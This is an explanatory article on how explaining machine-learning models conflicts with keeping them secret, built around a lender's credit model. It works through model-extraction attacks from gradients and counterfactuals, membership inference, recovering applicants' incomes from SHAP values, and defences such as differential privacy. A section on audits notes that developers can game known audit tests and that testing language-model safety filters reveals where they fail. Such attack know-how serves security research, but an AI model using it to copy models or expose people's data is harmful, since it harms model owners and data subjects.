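# Interpretability and Security: When Explaining a Model Conflicts with Protecting It

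## What it means to explain, hide and audit a model

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model gets from its input to its output. Banks, hospitals, police forces and intelligence services use models to make or support decisions about people, and those people, courts and regulators often want reasons. Giving reasons can weaken security, because someone who learns why a model produced an output also learns something about the model and sometimes about the data used to build it. The owner may have good reason to keep both secret.

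Suppose a lender refuses a loan to anyone with an income below $5,000 and to anyone without a job. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) uses rules of this kind and calls a collection of them a decision set. Each rule has one or more conditions, and the lender refuses any applicant who meets all the conditions of at least one rule.

### Weights, explanations and faithfulness

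A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does, so anyone who copies them has the model. In the lender's rule, the figure of 5,000 is the closest thing to a weight, if the lender found it by fitting the rule to past loans. A large neural network has billions of weights and uses the same ones for every input. From the weights and the input it computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one applicant to the next.

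An explanation is any statement or artefact, beyond the output itself, that indicates why a model gave that output. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks that exploit explanations, write it as e(x) = φ(f_D, x; R), where x is the input, f_D is the model trained on dataset D, φ is the method that produces the explanation, and R is anything else the method uses, such as a set of background records. A feature-importance explanation scores how much each input feature mattered. A counterfactual explanation gives a nearby input that would have received a different decision, such as the same loan application with an income of $5,000, which would have been approved. An influence explanation identifies the training records that most affected the result, such as those of particular past borrowers. Because e(x) depends on D, an explanation can reveal information about the training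 data as well as the model.

Many explanations are post hoc, meaning that a separate method computes them after the model has produced its output. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, score the features of an input but do not show the model's own logic. Zhong and colleagues object that such explanations are often unfaithful. They add that even correct ones are generally incomplete, because they list a few variables that might matter and leave out how the model combines them. In the lender example, a post hoc method might rank postcode as important because low earners cluster in certain districts, although no rule mentions postcode.

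A faithful explanation matches the reasoning the model used. Zhong and colleagues define this formally for decision sets. Let f_r be the set of conditions in a rule that the refused applicant met, and let e be the set of conditions in the explanation. Then e is faithful if f_r ⊆ e, meaning that the explanation contains every condition of that rule. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with an income below $5,000, and the applicant is nineteen with an income of $4,000. "Income below $5,000" is a faithful explanation. "Income below $5,000 and aged 20 or under" is also faithful, but it reveals less, because nobody can infer from it that the lender also refuses older people on low incomes. A faithful explanation doesn't have to list every reason for the refusal. If the lender also refuses anyone without a job and the applicant has none, either reason is enough.

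A definition that allows the padded version suits an owner who wants to disclose little, but it can mislead the applicant about what to change. A nineteen-year-old who reads the padded version could reasonably decide to try again at 21, and the lender would refuse her again. The padded version is still logically defensible, because the lender could split its income rule in two, one for people up to 20 and one for people over 20, without changing any decision, and then quote the half that applies.

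### Three sources of opacity

A model is interpretable if a person can follow its decision logic once shown it. A model is transparent to a party if the owner has disclosed that logic to them, so a lender's model can be transparent to its credit department but not to its loan applicants. A model is opaque to someone who cannot follow its workings because the owner withholds them, they are too complex, or both.

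In her 2016 article *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three causes of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies and states, observers' lack of technical skill, and the complexity of machine-learning systems at the scale where they become useful. The distinction matters in practice because fixing one cause does little for the others. If a lender is hiding a rule with two conditions, it can end the opacity immediately by showing someone the rule. If it publishes the rule as several hundred lines of source code, most applicants are no better off. They need a plain-language version or a competent person to read the code for them. If the lender has replaced the rule with a large neural network, its own engineers can look at every weight and still be unable to say why an applicant failed. The lender then needs a simpler model, or research tools that can analyze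 how a complicated one works.

In *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, Søgaard (2024) calls a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. He tests the properties usually blamed for this by adding each one to a small, easily read model. Size makes a model inference-opaque, since no one could follow a decision tree (a nest of if-else questions) with millions of questions, even if each were as plain as "is the income below $5,000?". Non-linear logic does not, since a small decision tree is non-linear and anyone can read it, and neither do continuous numbers. So choosing a "simple" type of model doesn't guarantee interpretability, and a lender with a tree of that size has a complexity problem even if it hides nothing.

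Søgaard also defines training-opacity, which concerns how the training data produced the weights. Size alone does not make a model opaque in this sense, because a single parameter in a very large tree can still be computed from overall statistics of the data. Neural networks are harder to trace. Two identical untrained networks, given the same data in a different order, end up influenced by different records. A lender might therefore be able to explain how its model uses income, but not reliably identify which past loans led to that behavior.

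A recent reform by SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, applied all three remedies. SCHUFA is a private company with data on more than 68 million people. According to Mondaq's *The 2026 SCHUFA Score Reforms And Implications For Financial Services Firms*, on 17 March 2026 it cut the inputs to its consumer score from about 250 data attributes to 12 criteria and replaced percentages with points on a scale from 0 to 999. inSüdthüringen's *Verbraucher können nachrechnen* quotes SCHUFA as saying that each criterion receives points that reflect its weight in the score. Using fewer criteria reduces complexity, points that a consumer can add up reduce the skill required, and publication reduces secrecy.

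The list of criteria would have been much less useful without the points. In *So funktioniert der neue Schufa-Score*, Leitz quotes Julia Gerhards, a consumer lawyer. Gerhards complained before the launch that buying on invoice had lowered people's scores under the old system, and that the description of the twelve criteria did not show whether it still would.

### Audits and levels of access

In an audit, someone other than the developer examines a model to answer a stated question or check it against a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two activities that an audit may combine. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as the lender's assurance that no rule mentions postcode. Evaluation measures or describes what a system does, for instance by comparing refusal rates for men and women.

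How far an auditor gets depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define the levels in line with the usage of software testing:

- Black-box access lets the auditor choose inputs and see outputs. She can send the lender invented applications and record which ones fail.
- Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as output probabilities or certain activations. If the lender's model computes a probability of default, she can now tell a near miss from a hopeless case.
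- White-box access opens the whole model, including weights, activations and gradients (figures that show how the output would shift if a number inside the model changed slightly), and allows her to retrain it. She can read the income threshold for herself.

Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results. It needs a separate name because white-box access may not include all of these. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically covers weights, training procedure and source code but not training data. An auditor without the training data could see the figure of 5,000 but could not check whether the loans behind it were a fair sample.

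These labels are not used consistently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count retraining on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues allow it only from a near-white level upwards. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator is typically a firm that runs somebody else's model and has its logs and prompts but cannot see its internals. Casper and colleagues' usage is more helpful where secrecy is at stake, because it tracks how much of the model itself the outsider can see.

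Oksuz and colleagues point out that "black-box" can describe both a service that returns only a yes or no and one that returns a full gradient with every answer, although an outsider learns far more from the gradient. A lender therefore has to decide separately whether to hide the model's weights and whether to provide explanations with its answers.

### What the secrecy protects, and from whom

Five kinds of secret come up repeatedly, and each has its own adversary.

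- Weights, from rivals. A competitor who obtains them saves the cost of developing the model. One who cannot may still build a working copy from the model's answers, which is known as model extraction.
- Training records, from snoopers. The lender's past borrowers appear in its data. Membership inference works out whether a given person's record is among them, and model inversion reconstructs part of a private record, perhaps a salary.
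- Detection rules, from evaders. Suppose the lender also flags applications that share a telephone number with three others. Fraudsters who know this will buy more telephones. Charnock and colleagues raise the same worry about the safety filters on language models, since an evaluator who tests a filter directly learns where it fails, and a leak of that knowledge would help attackers.
- Classified sources, from adversaries. The lender has none. An intelligence service does, and if its model flags a shipment on the strength of an intercepted call, an honest explanation betrays the interception.
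- An auditor's test questions, from the developer. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's outputs on those cases and leave the underlying flaw alone. If an auditor sends the lender pairs of invented applicants who differ only in sex, and the lender recognises the pairs, it can treat them equally and carry on as before.

The test questions are unusual because the auditor needs to keep them secret from the developer. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit criteria to be protected against gaming, while accepting that many of a developer's own details are legitimately confidential.

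Leaks also differ in whom they harm. A lender loses some commercial advantage if its threshold leaks, while leaked loan records harm borrowers, who had no part in the lender's decision to use a model. Customers' privacy is therefore a strong reason to hide the records, but it doesn't justify hiding the threshold, because the number 5,000 contains no customer's record.

### Four positions for one lender

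Interpretability and disclosure vary independently, so the lender has four options. In the table, disclosure means disclosure to applicants and the public.

| | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | The lender publishes its two rules. An applicant can check her own refusal by hand, a journalist can look for unlawful grounds, and a rival can copy the rules. | The rules stay in the lender's files. Staff, and an auditor under a duty of confidence, can check the reasons for any decision. An applicant sees at most the reason she receives and has to trust it. |
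| Not interpretable | The lender publishes the weights of a large network. Anyone with the skill can run it on invented applicants and measure its behaviour. Nobody, the lender included, can state the rule. | The applicant sees only the outcome. The lender can count its refusals and cannot account for them. An auditor with black-box access can test for patterns in the outcomes. |

Zhong and colleagues argue for models that are interpretable but undisclosed, because companies that fear rivals will copy a readable model may otherwise keep using models nobody can follow. That is plausible, though they offer no evidence from lenders that this fear drives the choice. SCHUFA chose to disclose its main score under legal pressure, but it perhaps had less to lose than most, because a rival who copies the table of points still lacks the records of 68 million people.

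Even the top left corner of the table has a gap, because a consumer can add up the twelve entries in her SCHUFA score correctly and still not know which figures her bank used. At the end of September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung published an investigation of SCHUFA. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) summarises it as showing that other models exist alongside the published score, including a separate score for mortgages. The headline of *Bericht* (ntv, 2026) refers to "invisible" credit scores. *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (Rhein-Zeitung, 2026) reports that SCHUFA rejects the charge that it is less open than it claims, and that companies can obtain additional credit data on request. To find out which figures a bank used, someone has to compare them with the published rule, and the bank is unlikely to open its systems to every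 applicant who asks.

A lender might let an inspector examine its model. An applicant who is refused a loan has a claim to the true reason, and a regulator has a claim to the whole rule and to evidence that the lender applied it. The lender's competitors have no claim to either, but they can read whatever it publishes and pose as applicants to collect the rest. This raises the questions of who must be able to understand a model and how much secrecy must be given up to explain it to them.

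## How explanations reveal the model and its training data

A lender that explains its refusals gives the explanations to everyone who applies, including a rival who applies under invented names. The rival would have learned something from the bare decisions as well, so the explanations are responsible for only part of the leak. Oksuz and colleagues define that part as the difference between two attacks:

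Δ_XAI = M(A | o, e, K, Q) − M(A | o, K, Q)

A is the attack and M measures its success. In both terms, the attacker sees the model's output o, has background knowledge K and can send Q queries, but the attacker sees the explanation e only in the first term. For model extraction, M could be fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy gives the same answer as the original. For membership inference, M could be the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies.

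Ezzeddine and colleagues (2026) tested a membership attack on a model of brain-wave recordings. The attack was right 58% of the time without counterfactual explanations and 77% of the time with them. Oksuz and colleagues cite this result but caution that it comes from a preprint.

Many published attacks don't allow this subtraction, because they differ from older attacks in more than their use of explanations. Liu and colleagues (2024) ranked the regions of an image by importance, altered some of them and watched how the model's confidence fell. A version that altered regions without using any explanation also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations contributed less than the full attack's success suggests.

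### Five ways to get hold of an explanation

Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 attack studies and found five ways an attacker can obtain an explanation. The table applies them to the lender.

| Route | How it could happen to the lender | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Target-released | A rival applies under invented names and collects the refusal letters. | Less detail in each letter, and limits on how often one person can apply |
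| Attacker-derived | The rival varies the applications slightly and works out from the decisions which features matter. | Fewer or coarser answers |
| Secondary disclosure | A borrower posts her letter online, or a thief copies the lender's file of letters. | Access controls, encryption and early deletion |
| Privileged access | A contractor reads internal figures on how much each past loan influenced the model. | Tighter permissions for staff and contractors |
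| Released global artifact | The lender publishes a short decision tree that approximates its neural network. | Privacy tests before publication |

If the lender switches off its explanation service, the rival can no longer collect new letters, but it can still produce explanations itself with a method such as LIME, which needs only the model's answers. LIME submits many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the results. The resulting explanation makes better use of the answers without adding information to them, so the lender would have to restrict the answers to prevent this. Yan and colleagues (2023), cited by Oksuz and colleagues, found that an extraction attack kept part of its advantage when the attacker had to derive the explanations himself. Letters already sent to borrowers and anything the lender has published also remain available.

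Leaked letters put applicants at risk. SHAP divides a model's score among the input features. In a linear model with independent features, the exact share for income is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's income and the average. Suppose the weight is 3, the average income is 6 (in thousands of dollars) and the letter gives income a share of −6. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can calculate that the applicant earns 6 − 6/3 = 4, or $4,000. Toma and Kikuchi (2024) showed that inputs to linear regression can be recovered exactly in this way.

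With more complicated models, the attacker has to estimate a person's features. In an attack by Luo and colleagues (2022), the attacker submits records of his own to learn how features relate to SHAP values, then uses that relationship to infer a stranger's features from the stranger's SHAP values. Luo and colleagues demonstrated the attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. The stranger's record need not be in the training data, so measures that protect training data don't protect the stranger.

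Leaving a sensitive attribute out of a model does not fully prevent explanations from revealing it. Duddu and Boutet (2022) inferred attributes such as race and sex from explanations even when the model had never received those attributes, because other features correlate with them.

### Copying a model from its gradients

The input gradient is often the most useful explanation for someone who wants to copy a model. It lists how fast the model's output changes as each input feature changes. Many heat maps that explain image classifiers are processed versions of this gradient.

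Suppose the lender replaces its rules with a score, f(x) = w·x = 3·income + 1·savings − 5·debts, with all amounts in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 15. An applicant with no savings or debts still needs an income of $5,000. The input gradient of a linear function is its list of weights, so the gradient is (3, 1, −5) for every applicant, and a rival who receives one gradient has the whole scoring formula.

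If the lender returns scores without gradients, the rival needs three queries. It can invent one applicant with only $1,000 of income, one with only $1,000 of savings and one with only $1,000 of debt, who score 3, 1 and −5 respectively.

With only yes-or-no answers, the rival has to search for the boundary between approval and refusal. He invents an applicant with no savings or debts and tries different incomes, halving the range each time. Ten answers narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width and put the boundary at around $5,000. He then finds that an applicant with savings alone needs $15,000, and that someone with an income of $10,000 can have debts of up to $3,000. Three points fix the boundary, so about 30 answers reveal that the weights on income, savings and debts are in the ratio 3:1:−5. He can't learn their absolute size, but he doesn't need it to copy the model's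 decisions, because doubling every weight and the cut-off would leave them all unchanged.

The gap widens with the number of features. A linear model that takes 28-by-28-pixel images has 784 weights. Copying it takes one gradient, 784 scores, or about 7,840 yes-or-no answers using the same search to the same precision.

Lenders use probabilities more often than raw scores, but this barely protects the model's weights. If f(x) is the standard S-shaped (logistic) function of w·x, its gradient is f(x)(1 − f(x))·w. An applicant with a probability of 0.8 receives the gradient (0.48, 0.16, −0.80) and can divide it by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 to get the weights (3, 1, −5) again.

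Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended the argument to a neural network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = Σ w_i max(A_i·x, 0), summed over h hidden units

Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, A_i·x, and outputs zero if the sum is negative. These sums change sign along flat borders that divide the possible inputs into regions. Inside a region, the network is linear and its gradient is constant. When an input crosses the border of unit i, the gradient jumps by w_i A_i or −w_i A_i. So the attacker moves along a random line, finds each jump by binary search, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. After finding all h jumps, the attacker solves 2h linear equations to determine the signs.

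The method needs on the order of h log h queries, where h is the number of hidden units, regardless of the number of input features, d. An attacker who sees only the output values needs at least on the order of d × h queries. A network with 784 inputs and 100 hidden units has 78,500 parameters. Each gradient supplies 784 numbers, so any method needs at least roughly 100 queries, and this one comes close to that minimum. The proof requires the lists A_i to be linearly independent, and it doesn't cover deeper networks.

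Milli and colleagues ran experiments on deeper networks, using target models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their attacker had 10,000 unlabelled images of the same kind and trained a copy to match either the target's outputs alone or its outputs and gradients together. On MNIST, the copy of a small convolutional network (a common design for images) reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. For the same design on CIFAR-10, the figures were 100 and 10,000.

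Oksuz and colleagues describe the 1,000 queries as label queries, but the attacker received the model's numerical output each time, and labels alone would presumably have helped him less. A query with a gradient also returns far more numbers than a query without one. Ten MNIST gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 sets of probabilities for ten digits contain 10,000. Gradients mainly reduce the number of requests the attacker needs, which matters if the owner relies on limiting requests to protect the model.

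The saving was smaller for larger networks. For VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper image classifiers, gradients cut the number of queries needed for 75% accuracy only about tenfold. Gradients hardly helped when the attacker guessed the design wrongly and used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11. An attacker with no suitable images gained more from gradients. Using random noise as input, this attacker copied the MNIST convolutional network to 84% accuracy in 10 gradient queries, but reached only 71% after 10,000 ordinary queries.

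Oksuz and colleagues summarise work by Miura and colleagues (2024), who copied a CIFAR-10 model without any real images. Using gradients reduced the queries needed for 81% accuracy from 20 million to 2.5 million, but most services would probably still notice that many queries.

### Copying a model from counterfactuals

Few lenders would print a gradient in a refusal letter, but an applicant might ask for a counterfactual, which can reveal just as much. Suppose an applicant has an income of $4,000, savings of $500 and debts of $3,000. Her score is 12 + 0.5 − 15 = −2.5, and the lender refuses her. The nearest application that would have passed, by straight-line distance, has an income of $5,500, savings of $1,000 and debts of $500, which scores exactly 15. In thousands of dollars, the changes are +1.5, +0.5 and −2.5, in the ratio 3 : 1 : −5. A rival who sees this one counterfactual knows the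 ratio of the weights and a point on the boundary, and can reproduce every decision the lender makes.

Recovering the model this way requires a linear model and a service that returns the exact nearest point on the decision boundary. Otto and colleagues (2026) analysed this kind of recovery under similar assumptions. If a lender changes only the income figure in its counterfactuals, each letter reveals one boundary point, so a rival has to collect more letters.

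Attackers can copy a model well even with inexact counterfactuals. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) copied models trained on Adult, a dataset of US census records, and reached about 93% fidelity with 1,000 queries. Their attacker knew how each feature was distributed but not how the features varied together. According to Oksuz and colleagues, even an attacker with no knowledge of the distributions could beat an older method that used eight times as many labels and knew the distributions fully. The copies improved further when the service offered several different counterfactuals. This creates a conflict for lenders, because applicants benefit from a choice of ways to qualify. For decision trees and random forests (collections of trees), Khouna and colleagues (2025) used counterfactuals to recover exact working copies.

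Lists of important features usually reveal less, though an attacker can use them to choose which features to vary. In earlier work, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2024) used LIME and SHAP in this way to copy a model of breast-cancer data with 100 queries. The approach failed on images, where knowing that a single pixel matters is of little use.

Yan and colleagues (2022) ran one of the cleaner tests of the leak, using a single attack design to compare copies trained with and without feature-importance explanations. The explanations added at most 1.25 percentage points of accuracy on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, but up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On the easier tasks, the predictions alone had already given the attacker most of the information needed to copy the model.

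### Identifying training records

Membership inference is possible because a model behaves differently around the records it was trained on. Training pushes the model towards confident, correct predictions on those records, which tends to move the decision boundary away from them. New records more often fall close to the boundary.

Gradients are usually larger near the boundary. In the lender's probability formula, an applicant with a probability of 0.5 has a factor f(x)(1 − f(x)) of 0.25 and a gradient of (0.75, 0.25, −1.25). At a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.0099 and the gradient is about (0.03, 0.01, −0.05), roughly 25 times smaller. A small gradient therefore suggests that the model gives a record a probability near 0 or 1, perhaps because the record was in its training data.

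Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, used a model's explanation of a record to infer whether the record was in its training data. For an explanation φ with entries φ_i and mean μ, they computed Var(φ) = Σ(φ_i − μ)² and classed the record as a training record if Var(φ) was at or below a threshold τ. To set the threshold, the attacker trains "shadow" models on similar data, knowing which records are in their training sets. Half of the candidate records in the experiments were training records, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

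The attack succeeded on two of the six datasets. One contained shopping histories with 600 yes-or-no features, and the other contained Texas hospital stays with 6,170. Both models had partly memorised their training data. The hospital model, for instance, was 98% accurate on training records and 52% on new ones. On the Adult dataset and a dataset of diabetic patients, the models performed about equally well on training and new records, and the attack was no better than guessing.

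However, memorisation alone did not make the attack work. It failed on the CIFAR-100 model even though that model was 97% accurate on its training images and only 29% accurate on new ones. This was because gradients vary so much from image to image that whether an image was in the training set makes little visible difference.

Shokri and colleagues also tested whether explanations help an attacker who already knows the model's loss on a record, a measure of how wrong its prediction was. They found no evidence that explanations revealed anything more. By the formula of Oksuz and colleagues, the leak in that case was roughly zero. It could be much larger for a service that returns only a yes-or-no answer and an explanation, since the explanation may then be the attacker's only useful signal.

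Influence explanations carry a more direct risk because they show actual training records to the person who asks. Shokri and colleagues found that the explanation for a training record's prediction often included that same record, and that an attacker could reconstruct almost the entire training set when the data had many features. Records of minorities were at high risk, since unusual records tend to have more influence on training.

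A later attack appeared to find much larger leaks from ordinary explanations. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of traffic-sign images. It measured the share of training records an attacker could identify while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of records outside the training set. At that error rate, random guessing would identify 0.1% of training records. This measures harm better than average accuracy does, because an attacker who is certain about a few people can hurt them even if he is guessing about everyone else.

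With default settings and only the explanations, the attack identified 10.38% of training records on CIFAR-10 from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On the traffic signs, it identified 43.52% from integrated gradients, which average the gradients at points between a blank image and the real one. It identified the most, 80.80%, on the same dataset from Anchors, which produces if-then rules.

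The design of the attack makes these figures hard to interpret. Ben Hmida and colleagues first took the shadow model's training and non-training images from the same source, as is usual. On CIFAR-10, this attack identified between 0.07% and 0.52% of training records, depending on the explanation method, or from chance to about five times chance. Success rose sharply when they took the non-training images from a different source. An attack trained this way may partly learn to tell the two sources apart rather than to recognise records the target model has seen. They also reported the best of 20 runs, which is reasonable for estimating the worst case but doesn't show how well a typical attacker would do.

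The most relevant figures for lenders come from Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel (2023), who used the distance between an applicant and her counterfactual to infer whether her record was in the training data. In the result that Oksuz and colleagues highlight, on a dataset of home-equity loans, the attack identified 5.13% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training data, about five times the rate expected from guessing. On other datasets, the attack performed close to chance in several settings.

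### Noise and differential privacy

Blurring the explanations protects against some attacks better than others. In experiments by Milli and colleagues, the blurring method SmoothGrad gave an attacker trying to copy the model practically the same advantage as raw gradients. For membership inference, Shokri and colleagues found that their attack on SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. A lender that used SmoothGrad could therefore protect its borrowers' data somewhat and still have its model copied.

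For explanation methods that have no settings to tune, Ben Hmida and colleagues clipped extreme values, set small ones to zero and added random noise. For the other methods, they searched for settings that leaked less. SmoothGrad's figure on CIFAR-10 fell from 10.38% to 0.84%, and integrated gradients' figure on the traffic signs fell from 43.52% to 15.88%. They report reductions of 46.5% to 95% overall, with an average loss of explanation quality of at most 3.3%.

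The quality figure measures only how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so a method that gave every applicant the same explanation would get a perfect score. Blurring explanations can also fail to stop an attacker from copying the model. When Yan and colleagues (2023) perturbed the explanations their attacker received, the accuracy of the copied models changed by no more than 0.65 percentage points.

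Protecting only a model's predictions can still leave its training data exposed through the explanations. MemGuard, an earlier defence, adds noise to a model's confidence scores to confuse membership attacks. Oksuz and colleagues report that the attack by Liu and colleagues remained strong against MemGuard because the explanations still revealed information about membership.

A training procedure is differentially private if adding or removing one record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε gives stronger protection. This guarantee also covers any explanation computed only from the finished model, because further computation can't add information about a record that the model doesn't already contain.

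The protection depends heavily on ε. Ignoring δ, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of non-training records can correctly identify at most e^ε × 0.1% of training records. With ε = 1, the limit is 0.27%. With ε = 8, which Ben Hmida and colleagues used for comparison on CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 298%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. Private training still reduced the measured leak for many methods, but it lowered the models' performance by 2.5% to 10%. It did little for Anchors, which still exposed 41.79% of training records on CIFAR-10, compared with 45.44% without private training.

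Even with a small ε, private training protects only the records used in training. A rival can still copy the model, and a thief can still work out an applicant's income from her letter. To protect the model, Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano (2024) applied differential privacy to the generator that produces counterfactuals. According to Oksuz and colleagues, copies made with the private counterfactuals were close to those made with none, and the counterfactuals remained somewhat useful to applicants. The protection makes each counterfactual a less exact guide to the boundary, which applicants are trying to find too.

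### True explanations that reveal little

Adding noise to an explanation makes it less accurate, which is a problem if the applicant has a right to the real reason. Zhong and colleagues propose Faithful Defense, a defence for rule-based models that adds true statements instead of noise. It relies on their definition of faithfulness, which allows extra statements as long as a rule that the applicant met appears in full.

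The padding hides more when it excludes more past applicants. Suppose the lender has records of 200 past applicants with incomes under $5,000, and 30 of them were aged 20 or under. If a letter gives the reason as "income under $5,000", the reader learns how the model treats all 200. If it gives the reason as "income under $5,000 and aged 20 or under", the reader learns how the model treats only those 30 and can't tell what happens to the other 170.

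The defence looks for the faithful explanation e that covers the fewest past applicants, subject to a limit on length:

minimise supp(e, X̃) over faithful e, subject to |e| ≤ l

Here supp(e, X̃) is the number of records in the dataset X̃ that meet every condition in e, and |e| is the number of conditions in e. Since e must include the rule, the lender chooses only which conditions to add. In practice, Zhong and colleagues apply the limit l only to the added conditions.

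Each added condition excludes some of the records the rule covers, so leaving as few records as possible means excluding as many as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem from computer science, which involves choosing a limited number of sets that together contain as many items as possible. The problem is hard because the sets can overlap. Suppose "aged 20 or under" excludes 170 of the 200 low earners, "savings under $1,000" excludes 120 and "no car" excludes 60. If 110 of the 120 are already among the 170, the savings condition would exclude only 10 more people. If 35 of the 60 are already among the 170, "no car" would exclude 25 more and is the better second choice. The padded explanation would then cover 5 people.

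No known fast method always finds the best combination. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds whichever condition excludes the most remaining records, is guaranteed to exclude at least 63% as many records as the best combination would. It usually took less than a tenth of a second. The lender can also use an integer-programming solver, which is slower but can find the best combination.

As part of the defence, the lender also reuses an old explanation whenever it fits a new applicant. Without this precaution, an attacker could compare letters to identify the real conditions, which would appear in every letter based on the same rule while the padding varied.

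Zhong and colleagues tested the method on three credit datasets: 10,459 records from the credit-scoring company FICO, 1,000 from a German dataset and 480 from a set of loan decisions. The attacker could send 2,000 queries and knew each feature's individual distribution. He could choose queries at random outside the areas that earlier explanations covered, choose them by a statistical measure of how informative they would be, or change important features just enough to leave the area covered by the latest explanation. He then trained a copy of the model on the answers, using the explanations as extra rules.

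On the FICO and German data, the defence usually made copying harder than when the lender quoted its full rule or padded it with random conditions, and sometimes about as hard as when it gave no explanation. The advantage was less clear on the loan dataset. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the defence works better on larger datasets. A budget of 2,000 queries is also more than four times the number of records in the loan dataset, so the attacker may have had enough answers not to need the explanations.

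To check faithfulness, they treated the explanations as rules and measured what share of the applicants the model approved would be refused by the rules. The rate for the padded explanations was zero on all three datasets. This follows from the definition, since anyone who meets all the conditions in a padded explanation also meets the real rule. The LIME figures are more informative. Its explanations would have refused 19.78% of the applicants the model approved on the FICO data, 15.71% on the German data and 3.33% on the loans.

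Truthful explanations make a model harder to keep secret. Against an attacker who changed important features, Faithful Defense protected the model as well as LIME or better for about the first 1,000 queries, and then sometimes slightly worse. An attacker can build a faithful explanation into his copy of the model knowing that it is correct, whereas a LIME explanation may mislead him.

The defence proposed by Zhong and colleagues omits counterfactuals, partly because they would reveal which features the model uses, so refused applicants don't learn what to change. Oksuz and colleagues note that the defence also doesn't protect past borrowers.

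Zhong and colleagues accept that no defence of this kind can stop a large attack, because someone with enough queries can copy a model from its decisions alone, so they aim to slow the attacker down. The strongest copies in their tests used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They give these copies less weight because a rival lender could not use them to produce faithful explanations of its own. This limitation would deter a competitor who has to justify decisions to customers, but not a fraudster who only wants to know which applications will pass.

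## Does an opaque model resist attack better?

A lender worried about these leaks could stop explaining its decisions. It would keep its rules, training data and model design secret, and its letters would contain only a yes or a no. The argument for this is that attackers need to know how a system works, and opacity protects the system by denying them that knowledge.

The conclusion follows only if both premises hold without exception. If knowledge helps an attacker but is not necessary, or if opacity only delays the attacker, the lender has made an attack harder without preventing it. Relying on attackers not knowing how a system works is called security through obscurity, a phrase computer scientists usually intend as a criticism.

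### Kerckhoffs's principle and open designs

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher system must stay secure even if the enemy obtains it, as long as the key stays secret. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later condensed this to "the enemy knows the system being used".

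A key is a short random number that the sender and receiver share. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes and has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. An army that loses a cipher machine can choose a new key the same day. If its security had depended on keeping the machine's design secret, the army would have to design a new machine and replace every one in the field.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, describe how the wider field of computer security came to accept this view. They concede that hiding a design helps in a narrow sense, because attackers who face good defences must first work out what those defences are. But they object to secrecy as the main protection because it gives owners false confidence and keeps out people who would have found and reported the flaws.

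The change took decades, and researchers who reported flaws in the early years often faced legal threats. The encryption company RSA was an exception. In 1991 it offered prizes for solving the mathematical problem behind its product. Many companies now pay for reports of flaws. NIST, the American standards body, selects ciphers through public competitions that require entrants to publish their full designs. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the owner privately and delay publication to give the owner time to fix it.

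Anonymised data is one of the better examples of what publishing attacks has achieved. Companies and public bodies used to remove the names from census records, viewing histories and similar files, then release them. Some specialists doubted that this was safe, but Hall and colleagues report that practice changed only after researchers identified people in the released files. The research that followed produced differential privacy, but the people in those files remained exposed because nobody could recall the data.

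All this comes from experience rather than measurement. Hall and colleagues describe much of it as folklore with few written records, and they don't compare how often attackers break into open and closed systems. They also pass on security specialist Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people study it and the developers fix bugs promptly, so a lender that publishes its rules gets little of the benefit if nobody reads them.

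### Where a model differs from a cipher

Kerckhoffs's advice assumes that an owner can separate the design from the secret, but a network's weights are both. The lender could publish the network's layout and training method and treat the weights as the key, but they would make a poor key. Changing a cipher key protects new messages from someone who stole the old key, whereas stolen weights work just as well after the lender retrains its network. If the new network learned from the same loans, the stolen one will still predict most of its decisions.

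A good cipher also gives an enemy no practical way to calculate its key, even from any number of encrypted messages and their originals. But a model's answers reveal its decision logic, which is why a rival can copy the lender's model by sending in applications.

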